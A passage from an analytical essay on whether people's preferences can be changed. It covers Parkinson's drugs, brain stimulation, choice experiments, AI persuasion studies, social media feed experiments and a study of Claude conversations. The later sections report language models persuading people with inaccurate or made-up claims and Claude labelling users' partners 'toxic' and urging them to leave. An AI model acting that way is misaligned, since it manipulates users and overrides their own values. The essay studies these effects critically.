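Estimates of how many patients have impulse control disorders vary widely. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found published rates from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent. The German Society of Neurology's guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, cites the largest survey, in which 14 per cent of more than 3,000 patients had at least one such disorder and a third of those had more than one. It also cites a French study in which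 46 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists developed one within five years. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease reported at least one impulsive behaviour.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 14 per cent is the share of patients, on all kinds of treatment, who had a disorder when surveyed. The French figure covers only patients on agonists and is the share who developed a disorder over five years, or about 12 per cent a year if the risk were constant. The European survey included milder behaviours, such as "hobbyism", or excessive devotion to a hobby.

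*Impulse-Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Molde, Moussavi and colleagues, 2018) pooled 14 studies comparing 2,371 patients with 2,168 healthy people, but this comparison can't by itself separate the effects of the drugs from those of the disease. The European survey compared groups of patients instead. Every behaviour it covered was more common among patients taking agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among those who had stopped.

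Doctors don't prescribe agonists at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, patients with depression or anxiety were more likely to report compulsive eating and shopping. Still, the lower rates among people who had stopped taking agonists suggest that the urges often fade without the drug. Some of these people probably stopped because they were gambling or overeating. If so, the group started with a higher proportion of people prone to these urges, which makes its lower rates more striking.

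The survey also suggests that the drugs are an imprecise way to change wants. Binge eating affected 23.2 per cent of patients, compulsive shopping 15.1, hobbyism 14.7, hypersexuality 11.7 and pathological gambling 4.2, so giving someone an agonist would usually fail to make them a gambler. The drugs seem to strengthen the pull of rewards in general, while the patient's history and surroundings probably help determine which reward takes over. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes a syndrome in which people crave the dopamine drugs themselves, even when they have no trouble moving, much as Portenoy's patient craved her stimulator.

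Electrodes can change wants just as haphazardly. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgeons implanted electrodes, began attacking hospital staff and his family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and an antipsychotic drug eventually brought his symptoms under control. The paper compares patients with such impulses to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a craving he doesn't endorse.

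### A choice between mania and immobility

In most of these cases, doctors could reduce the current or the dose if the patient's wants became a problem. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease for whom doing so had terrible consequences. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation now made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and his doctors considered him incompetent to make decisions.

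When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but he could no longer get out of bed, and they found no setting that left him both lucid and mobile. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of the treatment, that the gap between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well.

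The doctors relied on the choice the patient made when he was not receiving stimulation, because they considered him competent then. He chose stimulation even though it made him manic. In accordance with his wishes, he went to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

Besides his clearer understanding of the options, the doctors had good reason to ask him with the current off because mania might have made him want to stay manic whether or not it was good for him. An answer he gave without stimulation couldn't be a product of the mania. He had also lived in both states, so Wei Dai's worry about inexperience didn't apply to him.

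But without stimulation he was bedridden, and a person who can't get up may give too much weight to being able to move. His choice also made him manic, and the doctors would not accept his consent in that state, so he could no longer confirm or withdraw the decision. They could still turn the stimulation down and ask him again. The people rewritten by denisbider's machine have this safeguard only if the machine keeps a way to restore their earlier preferences.

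His reasons for this choice are unclear. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt authentic with the stimulator on and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation of the case, not on anything the patient said. A simpler possibility is that he wanted to walk, and accepted mania because the alternative was to be lucid but bedridden. He would presumably have chosen to be both mobile and lucid if his doctors could have offered that.

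Asking a patient what he wants while he is competent settles which preference to follow only if he is competent in just one state. Mr. B. seems perfectly competent whether the stimulation is on or off, but he wants different music in each state. Nobody has to decide which taste should prevail, because he can play whatever he likes. If he had wanted to stay married in one state and to divorce in the other, the doctors' test of competence would not have helped anyone decide which wish to follow.

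### Does stimulation change the self?

Ethicists have discussed cases like these at length, often as changes of personality, identity or self. Gilbert and colleagues have questioned how much evidence there is that deep brain stimulation causes such changes. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review covering ten years, gives them some support. Of the 77 works it included, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and two presented quantitative data. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) also point to a lack of randomised trials in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*

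Leentjens and colleagues warn that doctors increasingly base new uses of stimulation on case histories and small series, where publication bias is a serious danger. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, notes that side effects tend to be less severe in large series from experienced centres.

Some patients do change, however. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, cites Parkinson's patients who became hypersexual and others who reported greater apathy. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality as the most common disorders after the operation, but also notes that some studies found better impulse control. The changes can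 persist after the device is switched off, as in the case reported in *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (2018).

Part of the dispute is about how to define personality. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses a definition from Synofzik and Schlaepfer that includes sensory and motor states, so that stopping a tremor changes the patient's personality. Leentjens and colleagues consider only a person's self-understanding, values, roles and habits, and point out that divorce or the death of a spouse can change these too. They think the ethical question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. Mr. B. plainly experienced his change as liberating.

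Doctors can't always rely on patients' own satisfaction to judge whether stimulation needs adjusting, though. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people who became hypomanic, or mildly manic, after the operation and didn't realise it. Both could move far better and had no complaints. Their families reported harmful behaviour, which stopped when doctors readjusted the stimulation.

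Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, propose judging authenticity by a person's values over time, not only at one moment. They also distinguish the authenticity of traits from that of values, which helps in assessing Mr. B's case. He lost a lifelong trait, his anxiety, but he had sought treatment for it, so the loss fit his existing values. His love of Johnny Cash is harder to classify because his earlier values neither supported it nor ruled it out.

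Better trials would help, but perhaps less than Gilbert and colleagues hope. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) reply in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that the trial designs Gilbert's group calls for may not show whether stimulation directly causes changes in personality. The change may come about indirectly. For example, a man whose obsessions have gone may become more sociable because he now has time for his friends. Averages can also hide changes in individual patients. If stimulation made ten of 100 patients much more impulsive and another ten less impulsive by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though a fifth of the patients had changed.

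## Controlled experiments on changing what people prefer

Psychologists can run the controlled tests that the clinical cases lacked, at least for minor preferences. But a volunteer may answer differently afterwards even if her preferences haven't changed, because she learned a relevant fact, misremembered her earlier answer, or answered carelessly the first time.

### What would count as a change

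The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explaining nearly every apparent change of taste by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill.

In Stigler and Becker's model, people want goods for what they can produce with them. A concert-goer combines a ticket, an evening and a trained ear to produce "music appreciation". Each concert trains her ear, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than before. She therefore consumes more appreciation, although she cares about it exactly as much as she did. Stigler and Becker call her trained ear a form of consumption capital. Heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. A user determined to have euphoria takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, again with no change of taste.

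Advertising, on this view, changes what people believe. Let *x* be the amount of a product that someone buys, *A* the advertising she has seen, and *g*(*A*) how much she thinks each unit of the product contributes to something she wants, such as prestige. She then expects to get

*Z* = *g*(*A*) × *x*

units of prestige. If the product's price is *p*, each unit of prestige costs her *p* / *g*(*A*). Suppose she thinks a £100 necklace would bring her two units of prestige, at £50 each. If an advertisement convinces her that it would bring four, prestige now costs £25 a unit, and she may buy the necklace without caring about prestige any more than she did. The argument works equally well if the advertisement is false.

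An experimenter can test whether the advertisement changed her taste or only her beliefs by convincing her that its claim was false. If only her beliefs had changed, she should return to her old choice. If she still wants the necklace, and nothing else she knows, owns or can do has changed, then her taste has changed. To rule out practice and familiarity, the experimenter also has to give everyone the same exposure and vary only the intervention. The change has to show up again later too, because a preference is a disposition and a single answer is weak evidence of it.

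Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and a defender could reconcile it with almost any evidence. Mr. B. loved Johnny Cash only while his brain stimulator was running. He still had years of listening behind him when the battery ran down, so consumption capital can't explain why he went back to the Rolling Stones. If the current counted as an ingredient of his music appreciation, denisbider's machine would leave everybody's tastes unchanged too, and the hypothesis would no longer rule anything out. It is more useful to allow only what a person knows, has practised or can afford as rival explanations to a change in taste.

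### Liking what one has chosen

Since Brehm's 1956 experiment, psychologists have reported that people like a thing more after choosing it and like the rejected option less. Participants rate or rank a set of items, such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated or ranked close together, and then rate everything again. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of giving up something with good points for something with bad ones. People supposedly relieve this discomfort by adjusting their preferences to fit the choice.

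Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment can give this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates two posters 7 out of 10, but because ratings are a little haphazard, her true liking is 6.5 for one and 7.5 for the other. She chooses the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6.5 and 7.5, so the chosen poster seems to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost as much, even though her choice only revealed which poster she already liked better.

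Control groups that rated the items twice without choosing didn't solve the problem. About a quarter of choosers pick the item they had placed lower, and researchers often left these people out of the choosing group while keeping everyone in the control group. Chen and Risen also ran experiments in which the ratings spread apart before participants chose, so the choice can't have caused the spread.

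Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the effect by simulating ten people rating 80 items, repeated 10,000 times. The simulated preferences never changed, but each rating included some random noise. Chosen items still ended up above rejected ones, and the gap was larger after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern that psychologists had taken as a sign of dissonance. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem Chen and Risen offered as proof is wrong as stated, although a version of it can be recovered. The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, so it still shows that the effect can appear without any change in preferences.

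Researchers can avoid the objection by using a choice that can't reveal existing preferences. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a study in which Sharot and colleagues gave participants a "blind" choice, where they felt they were choosing but weren't. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing something therefore seems to make people say they like it modestly more.

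The change may also last. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people rated holiday destinations higher just after choosing them and again three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves instead of following a computer's instructions. What people already preferred could also explain this result, because only a free choice reveals those preferences and they would still be there three years later. The finding therefore depends on how well the researchers corrected for existing preferences.

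With real money at stake, the effect is harder to find. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, offered participants a choice between a lottery and an alternative that was randomly assigned to be plainly better or plainly worse. For example, someone with an even chance of £10 might see an alternative with an even chance of £8, or of £12. Almost anyone would keep the original lottery over the worse alternative and give it up for the better one, so the experimenters controlled the choice without deceiving anybody. Participants then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked the original almost equally often whether they had earlier taken it or turned it down. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* describes another experiment, in which participants had to compare the items directly, that also showed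 no sign of a change.

These results conflict with the meta-analysis less than they seem to. In the lottery experiment, the first choice was obvious, so nobody had a sacrifice to justify, and participants could see the exact odds and prizes. Few people can judge how much they want a particular holiday that precisely. Choosing probably changes preferences mainly when they are vague to begin with.

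It is also unclear whether choosing changes what people like or only what they believe they like. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who isn't certain whether she likes a shampoo but remembers buying it before, and infers that she must have liked it. She might drop that belief if she remembered that the shampoo had been on special offer. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling participants that their blind choice had not really been a choice, and then asking for their ratings again.

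### Answers that people never gave

People often fail to notice when an experimenter hands them something other than what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University call this choice blindness. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested for it in moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey, and the experimenters used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. When asked to discuss their views, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals. Participants often argued coherently for the opposite of the answers they had given moments earlier.

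Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, repeated the trick during a Swedish general election. Participants said how they meant to vote and answered questions on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly altered the answers to put each person in the opposite camp, then asked them to explain their views. They then summed up each person's score and asked again how they would vote. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and their voting intentions shifted.

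*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about the altered answers than about the others, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept something of their original attitude. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback led people to see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily. The feedback presented them as open-minded, and they might have reacted differently if it had presented them as indecisive.

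These tricks first change what people believe about themselves. A man who thinks he ticked "agree" looks for reasons why he agrees, and may then give further answers that fit those reasons. To apply the necklace test, a researcher would show him his original form and ask him again. If he went back to his first answer, the trick would have changed only what he believed about his own opinion. The Swedish participants did more than misremember an answer, because their voting intentions also shifted. But they stated their new intentions at the end of the same interview, and the Argentine result casts doubt on whether such shifts happen reliably.

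### Liking trained in a scanner

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States*, changed how much people liked certain faces by training their brain activity directly. Participants first rated 400 faces from 1 to 10, then rated 240 of them again in a scanner. The researchers used the scans to train a computer model to estimate each person's ratings from activity patterns in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain.

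The training took three days. Participants looked at 15 faces they had rated as neutral, and after each one they had to "somehow" regulate their brain activity to enlarge a green disk. The bigger the disk, the more they earned. The disk grew when brain activity resembled the pattern for faces they liked, for 12 participants, or the pattern for faces they disliked, for another 12. All 24 had the same instructions, and nobody told them what the disk measured.

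Twenty minutes after the training ended, ratings of the 15 faces had risen in one group and fallen in the other. Ratings of 15 other neutral faces, not shown during training, didn't change significantly in either group. The ratings of six control participants, who saw the same pictures without the training, didn't change significantly either. The further a person's brain activity had shifted, the more their ratings changed, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 24 participants, or 0.57 after the researchers removed the difference between the groups. No one guessed the purpose in the interviews, and after the researchers explained it, participants guessed their group no better than chance.

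This result passes most of the test for a change of preference. Both groups saw the same kind of neutral faces under the same procedure and earned about the same money, so neither familiarity nor reward can explain why one group came to like the faces more and the other less. The participants also learned nothing about the people in the pictures. The researchers chose the direction of the change beforehand and induced it without the participants knowing.

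But the preference was slight. The faces were neutral, so the training had no attraction or dislike to overcome, and participants spent three days working to enlarge the disk. Only 24 people had the training, and a rating 20 minutes later can't show whether they still liked the faces a week later or would have treated the people pictured any differently.

### Persuasion by AI

Conversation needs no scanner and can reach far more people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people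 who had no persuasive conversation.

A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, which were probably much larger models. Tailoring arguments to each individual added only about 0.4 points, though many people fear that AI will persuade this way. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Each extra checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

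*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against skilled human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. All the human persuaders except a group of ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of these debaters were world champions.

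| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best crowd workers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it included practice against the AI that had beaten them and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it was limited to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things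 up.

The last experiment measured behaviour. People talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effect had gone. Among the people who replied, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

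In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, almost none would remain after ten months. But 14 per cent remained in the 2026 study, which suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part is fairly durable, although the two studies used different models and issues.

Much of this looks like a change of belief. Someone who hears, rightly or wrongly, that a policy would shorten hospital waiting lists can come to support it without wanting anything new. Stigler and Becker's account of advertising fits the donations too. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. If donors come to think that a pound does twice as much good as they had supposed, the price of doing good has halved for them. If the conversation had made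 people lastingly more generous, they should also have given more of the new £1. A more direct test would be to correct the AI's false claims and ask people for their views again.

### How far these effects are from the scenario

Denisbider's machine works even on people who object to it, and the AI persuaders also had success with some opponents. Of the people who began by opposing the position they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. But the participants were volunteers who could end the conversation after two exchanges. They were also discussing public policy, and most people's views on a policy are less central to their lives than their work or their children.

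More powerful models may not close this distance by conversation alone. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only about 3.2 points. Repetition might do more. If every conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, 25 conversations would move someone almost half the scale. Nobody knows whether the shifts add up, which matters because people who use chatbots and feeds every day get far more exposure than these volunteers did.

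Laboratory experiments also give a biased picture of how much preferences can be changed. No ethics committee would let researchers try to make a volunteer stop loving her husband, so the experiments concern neutral faces, holidays and opinions on policy. They produced only small changes, which is good evidence about the methods they used but much weaker evidence about what somebody could do with better tools, more time and no need for consent.

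## Preference change among users of deployed AI systems

People who use feeds and chatbots for years also change their minds for reasons unrelated to an algorithm, and they sometimes answer the same question differently just because they are tired. To tell whether a system changed its users' preferences, researchers need to know how much the users' answers would have changed without it.

### How much people's answers change anyway

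Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured preference change on a difficult moral question. They asked laypeople which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session and could complete up to five sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

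These 404 people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients, although nobody was trying to persuade them. They were most consistent when nearly every detail favoured the same patient. If everyone gave their less usual answer to a hard question 20 per cent of the time, at random, two answers from the same person would differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A researcher who surveyed chatbot users at the start and end of a fortnight could therefore find that nearly a third of their answers had changed even if the chatbot had no effect.

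Some of the variation did not look random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each detail. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). About half the participants were in groups that tended to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. Another 153 gave unsteady answers and kept changing how much weight they gave each detail.

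Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from something like further reflection, and illegitimate if it comes from fatigue, wandering attention or another morally arbitrary cause. They want an AI that serves people's moral preferences to follow only the legitimate changes. But both kinds can look the same in the data. A man who by the fourth session bases his choices only on the patients' children may have worked out that children matter most to him, or he may want to finish the survey sooner. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show whether a change is legitimate, and that researchers would also need to know people's reasons.

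Random variation largely averages out when researchers compare large groups. The best evidence about deployed systems therefore comes from field experiments, in which researchers change what a system shows to a randomly chosen group of its users.

### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

Social media platforms used to show people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now use a feed algorithm, which selects and orders posts for each user. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users back to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers had predicted that this would reduce polarisation over political issues.

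The change of feed led people to spend much less time on the platforms, see more political and untrustworthy content on both, and see less uncivil content on Facebook. It didn't detectably change their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Guess and colleagues measured affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start.

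Related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, neither this change nor showing people fewer reshared posts altered political attitudes.

These null results are good evidence that removing the algorithm for a few months does little to change people's politics. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm never had any influence, because the participants had already been using it. If it had already shaped their views and which accounts they followed, those effects might have lasted after it was removed.

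### Turning on the algorithm on X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The researchers worked independently of X, so they had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

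The table gives percentages at the end of the experiment.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritise issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Have a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
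| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. On several questions, their views ended up close to those of the people who had been using the algorithm all along. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these measures, which agrees with the results from Facebook and Instagram.

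The likely explanation is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm showed them. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen with the algorithm off, at the end of the experiment. These feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see many of these posts.

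Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether the new opinions outlasted the algorithmic feed. They surveyed people who were still using it, and nobody in the experiment switched it on and then off again. The evidence for a lasting effect is indirect. It comes from the accounts people followed and from long-standing users of the algorithm, whose views stayed the same for seven weeks without it. Those users may also differ from people who had actively chosen the chronological feed. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but a difference in personality could still explain part of it.

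Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how polarised their feelings were. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. But feelings towards the other side can change quickly if a feed targets those feelings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) raised or lowered how often 1,256 users of X saw posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party for ten days. Gauthier and colleagues note that this influenced affective polarisation.

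It is less clear that people on X came to want different things, because the algorithm also changed what they were likely to learn. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. A woman who reads more posts about burglaries may make crime a higher priority only because she now believes it is rising. The survey didn't separate such changes in belief from changes in values.

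Experiments of this kind also miss any influence that reaches both groups. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* gives the example of people writing different posts because they know what the algorithm rewards. Users on a chronological feed read those posts too, so comparing the two groups would understate the algorithm's overall effect.

### Moral verdicts from Claude

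No comparable field experiment has changed how a chatbot talks to its ordinary users and then measured their values. The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues count a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's own values, by which they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. While talking to an AI, the person unconsciously gives in to pressure to put economic needs first. Their factual beliefs are still correct, but their judgement no longer reflects what they value.

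A transcript seldom shows what somebody's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for value distortion, which exists when users hand moral judgements over to the AI. At the mild level, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion. At the severe level, the user systematically relies on Claude to decide what is right. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also calculated a combined rate for moderate or severe potential to distort values, beliefs or actions. It was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software.

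In the cases rated moderate or severe for value judgements, users nearly always asked Claude for its judgement and rarely disputed it. Some asked repeatedly whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's value judgement had *actually* become distorted, but they found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. The zero is not very reassuring, because their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The count would miss a woman who leaves her partner on Claude's advice and regrets it a year later, as well as one who never regrets it because her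 values have changed to fit the advice.

This second woman's case shows a gap in the definition. If Claude changed her deeper values, her judgement would match them again and would count as authentic when measured against her current values. By that measure, Denisbider's machine would leave no distorted judgements. To count its victims, the study would have to compare their judgements with the values they held beforehand.

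Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Unlike the main sample, this one evidently included some cases of actual distortion of value judgements, and users rated those well below average. This is partly a result of the method, since regret was one of the signs used to identify actual distortion. Still, a user's approval at the time is a poor guide to whether the advice suited them. The share of rated interactions with potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

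Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked, has an interest in low figures, and outsiders can't check them by rereading the conversations. A Claude model also did the rating, and if it rates Claude's usual way of giving moral advice as normal, it may have missed cases that a person would have flagged. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but an error of one level could still mean rating a severe case as moderate. However, the company published unflattering findings about its product, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others could repeat the study on other chatbots. The rates are best treated as rough estimates for one product in one week.

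### Clicks and second-order desires

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what a platform shows each user, can make people less authentic without changing any of their desires. On his account, being authentic involves acting on desires that one endorses on reflection, an idea he takes from Harry Frankfurt, and also understanding oneself. Recommenders interfere with acting on endorsed desires because they learn mainly from behaviour. Brown reproduces a simplified version of how a platform might score a post, where *P* stands for the predicted probability:

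score = *P*(like) + 3 × *P*(comment) + 10 × *P*(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × *P*(fake account) − 7 × *P*(low-quality news) − 10 × *P*(clickbait)

A post that makes a man so angry that he is bound to comment gets three points for the predicted comment, while a post he is bound to like, and be glad to have read, gets one point for the predicted like. The formula subtracts points for some kinds of bad content, but it has no term for whether he wants to be someone who spends his evenings arguing.

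Brown imagines scrolling past one video and watching another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. Or he may think they are a waste of time, hate what he is watching, or have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him. The platform records twelve seconds in every case and will probably show him more videos like it.

There is evidence that many people want to want less of what they consume. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Though they were not paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day.

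This experiment also shows that Brown goes too far when he says that nobody can infer second-order desires from behavioural data. Setting a limit is behaviour, and it reveals a second-order desire fairly clearly. His criticism works better against the signals platforms rely on, such as clicks and viewing time. Formal models are the place to examine why a system that maximises those signals might change its users.

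Brown also thinks recommenders can help people understand themselves. He describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them about their own minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that House didn't simply defer to the recommendations, but answered for herself the question they raised.

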